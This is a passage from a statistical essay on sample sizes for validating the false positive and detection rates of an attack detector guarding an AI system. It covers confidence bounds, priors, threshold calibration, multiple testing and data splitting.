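The article recommends a prior that reflects what is already known. Suppose the company has good records of similar detectors on similar traffic, and that these support a beta prior with parameters 1 and 1,999, which has an average of 0.05%. The chance that the FPR is below 0.1% is then 86% before the test and 89% after the clean test of 200 calls. The average falls to 0.045%, and blocking would have an expected gain of about $436 a day. A company that trusted its records could reasonably start blocking on this basis, but almost all of its confidence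 would come from the other detectors, since the test added only three percentage points.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the related objection that the rule of three becomes too pessimistic when people combine several bounds. Suppose a company tests each of ten rules on a different set of 200 benign calls and sees no flags. Adding the ten bounds gives an upper bound of nearly 15% on the combined FPR. But if every rule's true FPR equaled its bound, the chance of ten clean tests would be about 1 in 10 trillion. Taken together, the clean tests limit the sum of the ten rates to about 1.5%.

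### Why "no significant increase" doesn't mean no increase

An operator may report that a detector's FPR is "not significantly above" the limit. This usually means that the operator assumed the detector was acceptable and found too little evidence to reject that assumption. If the company tested for an FPR above 0.1% in this way, a detector that flagged one of 200 calls would pass, even though its measured rate would be five times p*. The result would not be significant at the 5% level because a detector with a true FPR of 0.1% would produce at least one flag in 200 calls 18% of the time. Smaller tests are even easier to pass. A detector with an FPR of 1% would produce no flags in ten calls about 90% of the time.

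To justify blocking, the company has to start by assuming that the FPR is at least 0.1%, then look for enough evidence to reject that assumption. Confidence limits and significance tests correspond to each other, as Bowyer and colleagues explain, so rejecting the assumption at the 5% level is the same as finding a 95% upper bound below 0.1%. With no flags in 200 calls, the company can't reject the assumption.

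The same problem arises when an operator updates a detector. Suppose the old version flagged 1 of 200 benign calls and the new version 4 of another 200. If both versions had the same FPR, the new one would produce at least four of the five flags 19% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts. The company could truthfully report no significant increase, even though the measured rate has quadrupled. Combining the Wilson limits of the two rates gives a 95% interval for the change, from a fall of 1.1 percentage points to a rise of 4.6, which would mean 4,600 more wrongful blocks a day.

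With 200 calls per version, a one-sided Fisher test would rarely detect even a large increase in the FPR. If an update raised the true FPR from 0.1% to 0.5%, the test would detect the increase in only about 3 of every 1,000 comparisons. Kaur calculates that tests the size of current red-team suites would also often miss a real difference between models. If two models had harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a comparison would find a significant difference 15% of the time with 250 prompts and 59% with 2,100. A suite too small for this comparison may still put a useful upper bound on one model's rate.

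A better way to check an update is to set the largest acceptable increase in the false positive rate beforehand, then require the upper limit for the change to fall below it. If the company could accept 20 more wrongful blocks a day, the upper limit would have to be below 0.02 percentage points.

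## How many benign examples are needed

The company can tolerate an FPR of 0.1%. Its test of 200 benign calls produced no false positives, but that result is compatible with a rate almost fifteen times higher. The limit is realistic, since Berlin describes 1 in 1,000 as a practical planning point for automated action in AI security. How many benign calls the company should test depends on what it needs to show. A few hundred without a false positive can make blocking the better bet, but even 100,000 calls may be too few to prove that a fairly good detector meets the limit.

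### Proving that the rate is below the limit

Suppose the company will block only if the 95% upper bound on the FPR is below p*. If the test produces no flags, rearranging the formula for that bound gives the size of the test:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p*).

With p* at 0.1%, the result is 2,994.2, so the company needs 2,995 benign calls. Kaur gets the same figure for harmful outputs from a model, and gets 299 for a limit of 1% and 29,956 for a limit of 0.01%. Cutting the limit tenfold requires about ten times as many examples.

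The company can also allow some flags. It then needs enough calls that a detector with an FPR of exactly 0.1% would stay within the allowance no more than 5% of the time. That takes at least 4,742 calls if it allows one flag and 6,294 if it allows two.

The company has to choose the size of the test and the number of flags it will allow before it starts. Suppose it tests 2,995 calls, sees one flag, and adds another 1,747 calls in the hope of seeing no more. A detector with a false positive rate of exactly 0.1% would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

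### The chance that a good detector passes

A test of 2,995 calls is the smallest that could justify blocking under this standard, but most good detectors would fail it. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05% would gain the company $400 a day, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing, because it must produce no flags to pass. The company would therefore have a 78% chance of rejecting it, for an expected loss of about $310 a day.

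The chance that a detector with a given true FPR passes is the test's pass probability, which statisticians call power. It rises with the size of the test:

| True FPR | 2,995 calls, no flags | 6,294 calls, at most 2 | 19,439 calls, at most 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 87% | over 99% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 39% | 82% |
| 0.08% | 9% | 12% | 22% |
| 0.1% (p*) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

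All three tests give the same protection against a detector at p*. The larger ones are better at recognising detectors that deserve to pass.

To plan a test, the company picks a true FPR at which it would want the detector to pass, and a pass probability, such as 80%. For each n, it finds the largest number of flags c that keeps the upper bound at or below p*, then calculates the chance that a detector with the chosen FPR produces c flags or fewer. The test needs the smallest n for which this chance is at least 80%. If the true FPR is 0.05%, that is 19,439 calls with at most 12 flags. Allowing only 11 flags would reduce the test to 18,204 calls, but the pass probability would be just over 79%. If the true FPR is 0.02%, 6,294 calls are enough.

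A normal approximation gives nearly the same sizes and shows why they vary so much:

n ≈ [(1.645 × √p* + 0.842 × √p) / (p* − p)]²,

where p is the true FPR, 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.842 from the 80% pass probability. The gap between p* and p is squared in the denominator, so halving a small gap roughly quadruples the test. At a true FPR of 0.08% the company needs about 141,000 calls, and at 0.09% about 590,000. A detector at exactly 0.1% has at most a 5% chance of passing, however large the test is.

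The company would lose little by giving up on detectors this close to the limit. At a false positive rate of 0.09%, blocking gains only $80 a day, which could hardly pay for labelling 590,000 calls. A test designed around a rate of 0.05% or 0.02% is more sensible, because it reliably passes the detectors worth most to the company.

### Separate guarantees for separate groups

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the pass probability the availability of a certificate. It argues that researchers have paid more attention to whether a certificate can be trusted than to how often limited data can produce one. The paper studies gates that let a model act only when its output looks reliable, with a limit on the share of those actions that are wrong. This share has a different denominator from the FPR, but the binomial arithmetic is the same. Across 432 simulated settings,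 the paper's formula for the pass probability was off by an average of 0.07 percentage points.

In Priye and colleagues' main example, the limit is 10%, the true error rate is 5% and the pass probability is 80%, so a single group needs 179 examples. An operator might instead want a guarantee for each of fifty groups, such as fifty tools or fifty kinds of patient, with at most a 5% chance that any of the guarantees is false. They then test each group at the 0.1% level, which is 5% divided by fifty, and each group needs 450 examples. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each group needs 13,407. The number of examples needed per group therefore depends far more on how close the true error rate is to the limit than on the number of groups.

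The total still grows quickly because every group needs its own examples. To show that the FPR is below 0.1% for each of fifty tools, the company would need to test 6,905 calls per tool, or 345,250 altogether, without a single false positive. Even a detector with a true FPR of 0.01% would pass for any one tool only half the time.

A sample of mixed traffic can also contain fewer relevant cases than expected. In one of the paper's examples, a gate acts on half of all cases, so the operator samples 58 to get the 29 that a clean test needs at a 10% limit. The sample contains at least 29 only 55% of the time. A company that wants 2,995 calls to a rarely used tool has to sample until it has them, or take a larger sample than it expects to need.

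Merging groups reduces the number of examples needed, but a merged group can have a good average even when one tool in it performs badly. Choosing which groups to merge also takes data. In simulations, a planner given every group's true error rate obtained guarantees for 15.7 percentage points more traffic than a simple method that made the groups about equal in size. A planner that estimated the error rates from limited data gained only 0.5 points over the simple method.

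### Measuring the rate itself

An operator may want to know the FPR accurately instead of only showing that it is below a limit. Berlin derives a planning rule for this. The normal approximation puts the half-width of a 95% interval at about 2√(p(1 − p)/n), which is close to 2√(p/n) when p is small. If the operator wants a half-width of at most r × p, where r is the relative error, then

2√(p/n) = r × p, which gives n = 4 / (r² × p).

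Measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within a relative error of 25% takes 64,000 benign examples, and measuring it to within 10% takes 400,000. Multiplying both sides of the rule by p shows that the expected number of flags is 4/r², whatever the FPR. A relative error of 25% therefore requires about 64 flags, and a lower FPR requires more examples only because flags are rarer.

The rule is less accurate when there are few flags. In Berlin's own evaluation, the detector flagged 13 of 139,315 legitimate credit card transactions, a rate of 0.0093%. The rule gives an error of about 55% in either direction, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%, or from 46% below the measured rate to 71% above it.

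A precise measurement of the FPR may not show that it is low enough. If the company found 64 flags in 64,000 calls, the exact interval would run from 0.077% to 0.128%, and it still wouldn't know whether the true FPR was above or below p*. But a detector with a true FPR of 0.05% would almost certainly pass a test of that size.

In *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, Berlin and Saxe (2016) calculated how many files testers need for a malware detector's measured rate to have a 95% chance of falling close to the true rate. For FPRs between 0.001% and 0.1%, they concluded that testers need about a million benign files to come within 50% of the true rate. For detection rates, they recommended about ten thousand malicious files to come within 1%.

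The figure of a million comes mostly from the lowest rates in that range. The later rule gives 1.6 million files for an FPR of 0.001% but only 16,000 for 0.1%. An operator whose limit is 0.1% doesn't need a million benign examples unless it wants much more precision than Berlin and Saxe asked for.

They also found that small tests usually understate a detector's FPR when the true rate is low, although the measured rate is correct on average over many tests. The company's test of 200 calls is an extreme case. If the true FPR were 0.1%, most buyers who ran such a test would see no false positives, and a few would measure a rate at least five times the true one. Berlin and Saxe say that small samples are common in informal trials at the point of sale, and that even major testing services use them.

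Their warning that fewer than 100,000 benign files will make the FPR look too good is too broad, because the effect depends on the expected number of flags. With 100,000 files and a true FPR of 0.1%, or 100 expected flags, a test would understate the rate 49% of the time and overstate it 47% of the time. At 0.001%, or one expected flag, it would understate the rate 37% of the time and overstate it 26% of the time. They also tested their own detector on 1.3 million files and on a smaller set, whose size they give as 600,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. As they had predicted, the detector looked better at low FPRs on the smaller set, but a single comparison could easily show that by chance.

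### Choosing by expected cost

A company could also ignore the upper bound and choose whichever option has the lower expected cost. Suppose it is risk-neutral, which means that it cares only about the average result and not about how much the result might vary. If each wrongful block costs $8 however many there are, the expected daily gain from blocking is

$800 − $800,000 × (mean FPR),

so blocking is the better choice whenever the mean FPR after the test, called the posterior mean, is below p*.

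After n clean calls, the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior is 0.5/(n + 1), which falls below 0.1% at 500 calls. Under the uniform prior, it is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 0.1% at 999 calls. Both counts are much smaller than the 2,995 clean calls that the upper bound requires.

The difference between 999 and 2,995 comes almost entirely from the standard of proof. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) showed in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that the uniform prior is one of only two common default priors that agree with the rule of three. A company that starts from the uniform prior and requires a 95% probability that the FPR is below 0.1% needs 2,994 clean calls, almost the same as under the exact method.

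Banks face a similar choice when they estimate how often very safe loans will default. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) identifies a prior that reproduces the exact upper bound and compares that bound with the posterior mean. For the company, the posterior mean under this prior would fall below 0.1% after 1,000 clean calls.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes a case in which using the bound as an estimate gave a misleading answer. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the test's FPR at 0.023%. For a disorder that affects 1 baby in 250,000, that FPR implies a 1.8% chance that the child was ill. The authors' posterior mean for the FPR, based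 on both expert advice and the 13,000 results, implied a 5.3% chance. The bound is a cautious figure for the FPR, but using it made the illness look less likely, which is not cautious when a parent is deciding whether to seek treatment.

Others object to using a fixed confidence level for decisions at all. Manski (2019), in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data*, argues that hypothesis tests have little to do with choosing a treatment. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, hold that decision-makers should choose the treatment with the highest expected utility, and that the only valid reason to describe the uncertainty is to decide whether more information is worth having.

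The company's example shows why it helps to separate these two decisions. After 500 clean calls, under the Jeffreys prior, blocking has an expected gain of less than $2 a day and a 32% chance of losing money. The company therefore has almost no reason to start blocking, but a strong reason to keep testing. If it tests another 2,495 calls and then blocks only if the posterior mean is below 0.1%, its expected gain rises to about $350 a day. At a dollar per label, that gain would cover the cost of the extra calls in about a week. After 2,995 clean calls, even perfect knowledge of the FPR would be worth less than $4 a day.

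### How much the prior decides

The weakness of this approach is that the prior can determine the answer. The Jeffreys and uniform priors are both beta distributions whose two parameters are equal. If both parameters equal a, the company needs slightly more than 998 × a clean calls to bring the mean below 0.1%. That is 999 calls when a is 1, 500 when a is 0.5, and 100 when a is 0.1. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that these symmetric priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a detector they were considering buying.

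A prior based on real knowledge is better in principle, but it is easy to get wrong. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) considers a beta prior with the weight of ten examples and a mean of 0.1%, which is exactly the company's p*. A single clean call would lower the mean to 0.09%, and the company could start blocking, even though the prior seems modest.

Data move the prior so easily because it hardly resembles the belief it is supposed to represent. It gives a 90% chance that the FPR is below one in a million, and its mean is 0.1% only because it allows a small chance of much higher rates. The paper found that intervals based on this prior contained the true rate only about 10% of the time, even when the true rate equaled the prior's mean of 0.1%.

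A similar problem arises in the article on zero numerators, which considers a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject before a scan. The article assumes that the risk of a serious reaction has a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits these two judgments also gives about a two-thirds chance that the risk is below one in a million. A doctor who accepted the two judgments might reject the distribution if shown its full shape. With this prior, the mean risk falls to 0.022% after 167 patients without a serious reaction. The company should therefore check what its prior implies for very low rates, and how the decision changes under other reasonable priors.

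The case for using the posterior mean also depends on assuming that each wrongful block costs $8, however many there are. If frequent wrongful blocks drive users away, the company has to consider how likely high rates are as well as the mean.

### What a fixed 95% standard leaves out

A 95% upper confidence bound on the FPR doesn't require a prior. A detector whose true FPR is above the limit passes at most 5% of the time, and a vendor can't improve the result by choosing an optimistic prior. This matters when the people wrongly blocked would have no say in choosing the prior.

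But the company would use the same 5% standard whether a mistake cost it $10 a day or $10,000. Kaur instead derives the standard from the stakes. A clean test should reduce the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of L × O, where L is how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds before the test that the model is unsafe. A regulator who considers deploying an unsafe model 100 times worse, and who starts from even odds, needs 9,204 clean prompts to favour a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%.

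The company's two possible mistakes are much closer in cost. Suppose it thinks the FPR is equally likely to be 0.05%, at which blocking gains $400 a day, or 0.2%, at which blocking loses $800 a day. Wrongly blocking then costs only twice as much as wrongly holding back, so 462 clean calls are enough.

Manski recommends Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, which judges decision rules without a prior. One version compares rules by their worst average loss relative to a decision-maker who knows the true FPR. If the company blocks only if 500 test calls are all clean, it could lose up to about $360 a day on average by blocking when it shouldn't, and up to about $90 by not blocking when it should. With the 2,995 clean calls that the 95% standard requires, those losses are about $5 and $340, so the standard protects the company almost completely from wrongly blocking but leaves it exposed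 to losses from wrongly holding back. Among tests that allow no flags, the two worst losses are equal at roughly 870 calls, where each is about $140.

A company that bears the consequences of its own mistakes and has good records of similar detectors can reasonably decide by expected cost. If wrongful blocks mainly harm other people, or if an outsider has to accept the result, it is easier to defend a decision based on the upper bound on the false positive rate. A company with only a default prior has a weak case for stopping at 500 calls when benign examples are easy to collect and a few thousand more would satisfy either standard.

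### The sizes compared

The table gives the test size for each aim when p* is 0.1%, the company's value, and when it is 10%, the value if a successful attack costs $100,000. The allowances in the second column are for the 0.1% limit.

| Aim | Flags allowed | Benign calls, p* = 0.1% | Benign calls, p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean below p*, Jeffreys prior | 0 | 500 | 5 |
| Posterior mean below p*, uniform prior | 0 | 999 | 9 |
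| 95% upper bound below p* | 0 | 2,995 | 29 |
| 95% upper bound below p* | 1 | 4,742 | 46 |
| 95% upper bound below p* | 2 | 6,294 | 61 |
| Same bound, 80% pass probability, true FPR one-fifth of p* | 2 | 6,294 | 61 |
| Same bound, 80% pass probability, true FPR half of p* | 12 | 19,439 | 179 |
| Same bound, 80% pass probability, true FPR four-fifths of p* | 121 | about 141,000 | about 1,300 |
| FPR near p* measured to within 50% | no limit | 16,000 | 160 |
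| FPR near p* measured to within 25% | no limit | 64,000 | 640 |

If the limit were 10%, the company would need only 29 benign calls, none of them flagged, to show that its detector meets it, and its existing test of 200 calls would be more than enough. But if the company also wants to keep 95% of its 200-call sessions free of wrongful blocks, the limit of 0.026% per call still applies, and even a test with no flags would need 11,681 calls.

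## Setting the threshold and testing several rules on the same data

The test sizes so far assume that the company fixed its detector, including the threshold, before the test. Operators often choose the threshold using the same benign examples they test on, in which case a low measured FPR may reflect only that choice.

### A threshold above every benign score

Suppose the company's detector gives each call a score, with high scores for likely attacks. The company scores its 200 benign calls and sets the threshold just above the highest score. The measured FPR on those calls is 0%, but setting the threshold this way would give 0% for any detector, even one that scored calls at random.

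If a new benign call and the 200 already scored are independent draws from the same traffic, and no scores tie, each of the 201 calls is equally likely to have the highest score. The new call therefore has a 1 in 201 chance of scoring above the other 200, so the expected FPR on new calls is 1/201, or about 0.5%. At that rate, the company would wrongly block about 500 calls a day, five times as many as it can tolerate.

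More generally, if a threshold set by rank leaves c of n benign scores above it, the measured FPR is c/n and the expected FPR is (c + 1)/(n + 1). The difference matters most when c is small. With 50 of 50,000 scores above the threshold, the expected FPR is only 2% higher than the measured FPR, while Berlin puts the sampling error at about 28% in either direction.

The expected FPR is an average over many possible samples, but the company has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that a method can be right on average and still fail for everyone who starts from an "unlucky" sample. The company's true FPR exceeds p only if none of the 200 calls falls in the highest-scoring fraction p of benign traffic, and the probability of that is (1 − p)^200. The true FPR therefore has an 82% chance of exceeding 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding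 1.49%.

A fixed detector with no flags in 200 calls has the same 95% upper bound of 1.49%, so that bound still holds here. The smaller test sizes based on expected cost are no longer large enough. Under the Jeffreys prior, 500 clean calls were enough to start blocking because a clean result was evidence of a low FPR. If the company instead gets its clean result by moving the threshold above 500 benign scores, the expected FPR is 1/501, or about 0.2%, and blocking would lose about $800 a day even if the detector still caught 80% of attacks.

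### A threshold with a guarantee

Neyman-Pearson classification aims for the highest detection rate that keeps the FPR below a set limit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) describes a way to meet the limit with any detector that outputs a score.

They first tested the usual practice of choosing the lowest threshold whose measured FPR is within the limit. In a simulation with 1,000 data sets and a limit of 5%, only about half of the thresholds chosen this way had a true FPR below 5%. Averaging the measured rate over five separate parts of the data, a form of cross-validation, did no better.

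Their own rule uses n benign examples that played no part in training. If the threshold leaves c of their scores above it, the chance that the true FPR exceeds a limit α is at most

P(X ≤ c) = Σ C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to c.

The operator finds the largest c for which this chance is 5% or less, sets the threshold at the score just below the c highest, and flags only scores above it. The same calculation gives the number of flags a fixed detector may have. With 6,294 benign calls, for example, the company can leave two scores above the threshold.

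If the chance is above 5% even when c is zero, no other rank can meet the limit. The smallest usable sample is therefore the same size as the smallest clean test of a fixed detector:

| Limit on the true FPR | Benign examples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Tong and colleagues give 45 examples for a limit of 10% at 95% confidence, but their formula gives 29. The formula gives 45 for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence.

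This rule always produces a threshold once the sample is large enough, whereas a fixed detector can fail its test. But a smaller sample forces the threshold higher, so the detector catches fewer attacks. With 2,995 benign calls, the expected FPR is 0.033%, a third of what the company can tolerate. With 19,439 calls, the company can leave 12 of their scores above the threshold, which raises the expected FPR to 0.067% and lets the detector catch more attacks.

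With the smallest sample, a single unusual benign call can also determine the threshold. If the sample included the password message that PIGuard scored at 1.00, a threshold above that score would block almost nothing. Because p* is proportional to the detection rate, a threshold that halved the company's detection rate would also halve p*, to 0.05%.

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee requires no minimum number of training examples. With too few, the scores would separate attacks from benign calls less well, so the detector would miss more attacks at the same FPR.

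### Two calibration experiments

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) applied this kind of rule to software that detects defects in images of manufactured parts. Each threshold came from 150 defect-free images. For an FPR limit of 10%, the rule left eight of the 150 scores above the threshold, which gives 96.9% confidence that the true FPR is within the limit. On separate defect-free images, the average FPR ranged from 4.8% to 6.8% across nine combinations of detector and imaging method. The formula for the expected FPR gives 9/151, or 6.0%.

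On a second data set, one of six thresholds flagged 12.3% of 786 defect-free images. This can happen under the guarantee, since up to about 3% of samples may produce a threshold with a true FPR above 10%.

Deng calculates that 1.98% is the lowest limit a sample of 150 can support at 95% confidence. Even a threshold above all 150 scores gives only 77.9% confidence that the FPR is below 1%, and 13.9% confidence that it is below 0.1%. With 200 calls, the company would have 18% confidence that its FPR was below 0.1%.

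Berlin had far more data. He trained a fraud detector on 30% of 284,807 credit card transactions, set thresholds using 59,706 of the remaining legitimate transactions, and measured the false positive rate on the other 139,315. For targets of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the measured rates were 1.023%, 0.1005% and 0.0093%.

These results are close to the targets but don't show that the true rates are below them. The lowest rate comes from only 13 flags, and its one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.0148%, well above the 0.01% target.

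Berlin's method is designed to match a target FPR rather than stay below it, so about half of its thresholds should have a true FPR slightly above the target. His threshold for 0.1% flagged 60 of the 59,706 transactions used to set it. To give 95% confidence that the true FPR was below 0.1%, a threshold could have flagged at most 46. His threshold for 0.01% flagged six, and the same confidence would have allowed at most one. His method suits an operator who needs a predictable number of alerts, but an operator who must stay under a limit needs the stricter thresholds.

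Tied scores can also make a target FPR unreachable, because no threshold can separate them. Berlin says that 24 of the 59,706 legitimate transactions shared the highest score, which would rule out any measured FPR between zero and 0.0402%. This conflicts with his results, in which one threshold flagged 0.0100% of the same transactions. Ties can still cause this problem, especially in detectors with coarse scores, such as Cloudflare's scale of 1 to 99. Deng proves that the guarantee still holds with ties if the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold.

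### Extrapolating beyond the highest scores

A company with few benign examples might try to estimate the threshold from the pattern of its high scores. For example, if 20 of its 200 benign calls score above 2 and two score above 4, raising the threshold from 2 to 4 reduces the share of benign calls above it tenfold. If that pattern continued, a threshold of 6 would have an FPR of 0.1%, although no benign call in the sample scored that high.

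This assumes that the rarest benign calls follow the same pattern as the more common ones. Suppose that 0.3% of benign calls come from staff who write about prompt injection, and that these all score about 9. A sample of 200 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. If it did contain none, the company would see the same pattern and choose the same threshold, but the true FPR would be about 0.4%, or 400 wrongful blocks a day. A more sophisticated curve wouldn't help, because the sample would have no data on these calls.

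Berlin extends a straight line from the two highest benign scores to set thresholds for FPRs too low for his sample to measure. He says the resulting points are "not new statistical evidence" and recommends collecting more benign examples if an operator needs an FPR that low. Extrapolation can suggest a threshold worth testing, but the company would still need at least 2,995 new benign calls to show that its FPR was below 0.1%.

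### Fixing false positives and running the test again

Suppose the company tests a fixed detector on 2,995 benign calls and gets three flags. Its engineers add an exception for each of the three calls, run the same test again and get no flags. If the exceptions cover only those three calls, the detector will treat almost all other traffic as before. The upper bound on its false positive rate is still the one for three flags, 0.26%, not the 0.1% that a test of this size with no flags would normally support.

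Any detector can pass a test on the same calls after enough rounds of fixes. One with a true FPR of 1% would flag about 30 of the 2,995 calls, and after 30 narrow exceptions it would pass every time it was tested on them. Broader fixes might lower the true FPR, but the company can measure the improvement only on calls the engineers haven't seen. The old calls can still be used to check that later changes don't bring back the same mistakes.

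### Choosing among several candidates

Trying several detectors on the same data creates a similar problem. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the more hypotheses someone tests, the higher the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one. A detector with a true FPR of 1% has a 13% chance of flagging none of 200 benign calls. If the company tries ten such detectors on those calls and their errors are independent, it has a 76% chance of finding at least one with a measured FPR of 0%.

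*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as a set of hypothesis tests. The company lists every candidate before looking at the results, and assumes at first that each one's FPR is above the limit. It then calculates each candidate's p-value, which here is the chance of seeing so few false positives, or fewer, if the FPR were exactly at the limit. It accepts only candidates with p-values low enough to keep the chance of accepting any candidate whose FPR is above the limit at or below 5%. It can choose any accepted candidate, such as the one that catches the most attacks.

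The simplest way to set the cutoff is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of candidates. This works even when the candidates' errors are related, so they can all share the same benign calls. In Priye and colleagues' example of fifty groups, by contrast, each group needed its own. For a limit of 0.1%, a candidate with no flags needs a test of the following size:

| Candidates compared | Benign calls, none flagged |
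|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 5,296 |
| 100 | 7,598 |
| 1,000 | 9,899 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 2,300 calls to the required sample. The company must count every candidate it tried, including those it abandoned. It should also allow for some flags, since even a detector with a true FPR of 0.01% has only a 59% chance of producing none in 5,296 calls.

When the candidates are thresholds on a single score, the company can avoid the correction by testing them in a fixed order, which it must choose before seeing the data. It starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full 5% level, and moves to the next strictest only if that one passes. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. The company can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however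 many thresholds follow. In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, this method was much better than Bonferroni at finding acceptable settings.

They also used a related method to enforce two limits at once on an image classifier. The classifier had to reject no more than 5% of ordinary images as outliers, and the set of labels it gave for each remaining image had to include the correct one at least 99% of the time. At 90% confidence, the chosen settings broke the limits in about 10% of repeated trials, as the method allows. The outlier detector still rejected more than 99% of images from a different collection.

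Stopping at the first failure is essential to fixed-order testing. Uddin and colleagues start from the least strict threshold, continue past failures and accept the first threshold that passes. They say that fixed-order testing makes correction unnecessary, but their search gives bad thresholds several chances to pass. Continuing past failures wouldn't matter for an FPR, because raising the threshold can only remove flags while the number of benign calls stays the same, so both searches end at the same threshold. Uddin and colleagues instead limit the share of accepted inputs that are unsafe. The number of accepted inputs changes with the threshold, so the two searches can end at different thresholds.

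### Using several rules at once

The company might instead use all ten rules together and block a call if any of them flags it. To be 95% confident that all ten rules have FPRs below 0.1%, the company would need 5,296 clean calls. Even then, if the rules flag different calls, the combined FPR could be almost 1%, or up to 1,000 wrongful blocks a day.

It is better to test the ten rules as one detector. If none of them flags any of 2,995 benign calls, the 95% upper bound on their combined FPR is below 0.1%.

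If one rule causes most of the flags, the company may want to drop it and keep the rest. This is another choice made after seeing the data, so the Bonferroni correction has to cover all 1,023 ways to keep at least one of ten rules. With that correction, the rules the company keeps need 9,922 clean calls.

### Retraining the detector

A measured FPR applies to one version of a detector. Berlin says that retraining tends to change the scores, so an old threshold may have a different FPR in the new version, and the difference can be large. In his fraud detector, the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% was a raw score of 0.0207 and the threshold for 0.01% was 0.9993, so knowing that a threshold is set at a raw score of 0.5 tells you little about its FPR.

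Berlin solves this by recalibrating each new version with benign examples and converting its raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.5 always corresponds to a target FPR of 0.1%. Other systems can then keep their settings when the detector changes. Deng likewise recommends considering recalibration after changes to the detector, camera, lighting or production process.

The company can test a new version on old benign calls if nobody used them to train it or to decide what to change. But if it releases a new version every month and accepts a 5% risk of a bad threshold each time, the chance of at least one bad threshold in a year is 46%, assuming independent errors. To keep the risk for the whole year at 5%, it would need 5,478 clean calls for each version instead of 2,995, though all twelve versions could share the same calls.

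### How to split the data

The company can avoid these errors by dividing its examples into three parts before development begins. One possible split is:

| Part | Benign calls | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | As many as available | Train the detector, write rules and fix mistakes |
| Threshold setting | 20,000 | Compare versions and choose a threshold that leaves three scores above it |
| Final test | 6,294 | Run the finished detector once and accept it if it flags at most two calls |

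If the company chooses a threshold this way for one finished detector, the expected FPR is 4/20,001, or 0.02%, and the detector has about an 85% chance of passing the final test. Comparing many versions on the middle part may make the chosen one look better than it is, but this doesn't affect the final test.

If the detector fails, the company can add the test calls to its training data, but it needs new calls for the next attempt. A second attempt also raises the risk of accepting a bad detector to almost 10%, unless the company planned for two attempts and set a stricter standard for each.

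The company could instead use all 26,294 calls from the last two parts to set the threshold by Tong and colleagues' rule. It could then leave 17 scores above the threshold, for an expected FPR of 0.068%, and would probably catch more attacks. However, the guarantee holds only if nobody used those calls to train or choose the detector. If that is hard to ensure, a separate final test is safer. The final test should also include new attacks, because the measured detection rate of 80% applies only to the old threshold.

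## How many malicious examples are needed

The company's detector caught 40 of 50 malicious calls. The exact binomial method gives a two-sided 95% interval of 66% to 90% for its detection rate, which is wide for a security product. This uncertainty matters less to the blocking decision than the uncertainty about how often the detector flags benign calls.

### What the detection rate changes

p* is proportional to the detection rate D, and with the company's traffic and costs it equals 0.125% × D. That is 0.083% if D is 66%, 0.112% if D is 90%, and 0.125% if D is 100%. The 200 benign calls are consistent with an FPR anywhere from 0% to 1.49%, so no result from malicious examples could show that blocking is justified.

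The next labelled example should usually be benign, because the uncertainty about the false positive rate (FPR) is worth about $11,900 a day, while the uncertainty about the detection rate D is worth about $240. Suppose the company can label 50 more calls. If they are malicious and the detector again catches 80%, the lower end of the interval for D rises from 66% to 71%, which is worth $45 a day. If they are benign and the detector flags none, the upper bound on the FPR falls from 1.49% to 1.19%, which lowers the worst plausible cost by about $2,400 a day.

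The company can also allow for its uncertainty about D by requiring a lower FPR. If it assumes the detector catches only 66% of attacks, a clean test needs about 3,600 benign calls instead of 2,995. The chance that at least one of the two limits is wrong is then at most 7.5%.

Malicious examples are more useful when the detection rate may be close to zero. A detector that catches 2% of attacks has a p* of 0.0025%, and showing that its FPR is that low takes about 120,000 benign calls without a false positive. Running a few attacks can reveal such a detector with much less effort. If it misses the first ten, the 95% upper bound on its detection rate is 26%. It therefore makes sense to run a few dozen attacks before collecting thousands of benign calls.

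Malicious examples also matter more when blocking replaces a human reviewer. If staff already stop 75% of attacks, a detector that catches 66% would let more through and one that catches 90% would let fewer, but 50 examples are too few to distinguish the two. The same is true of a detector sold as protection, because customers who trust its detection rate may drop other safeguards.

### Sample sizes for a detection rate

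To measure D to within h on either side, at 95% confidence, the company needs about

n = 1.96² × D × (1 − D) / h²

malicious examples.

| True detection rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 9,604 |
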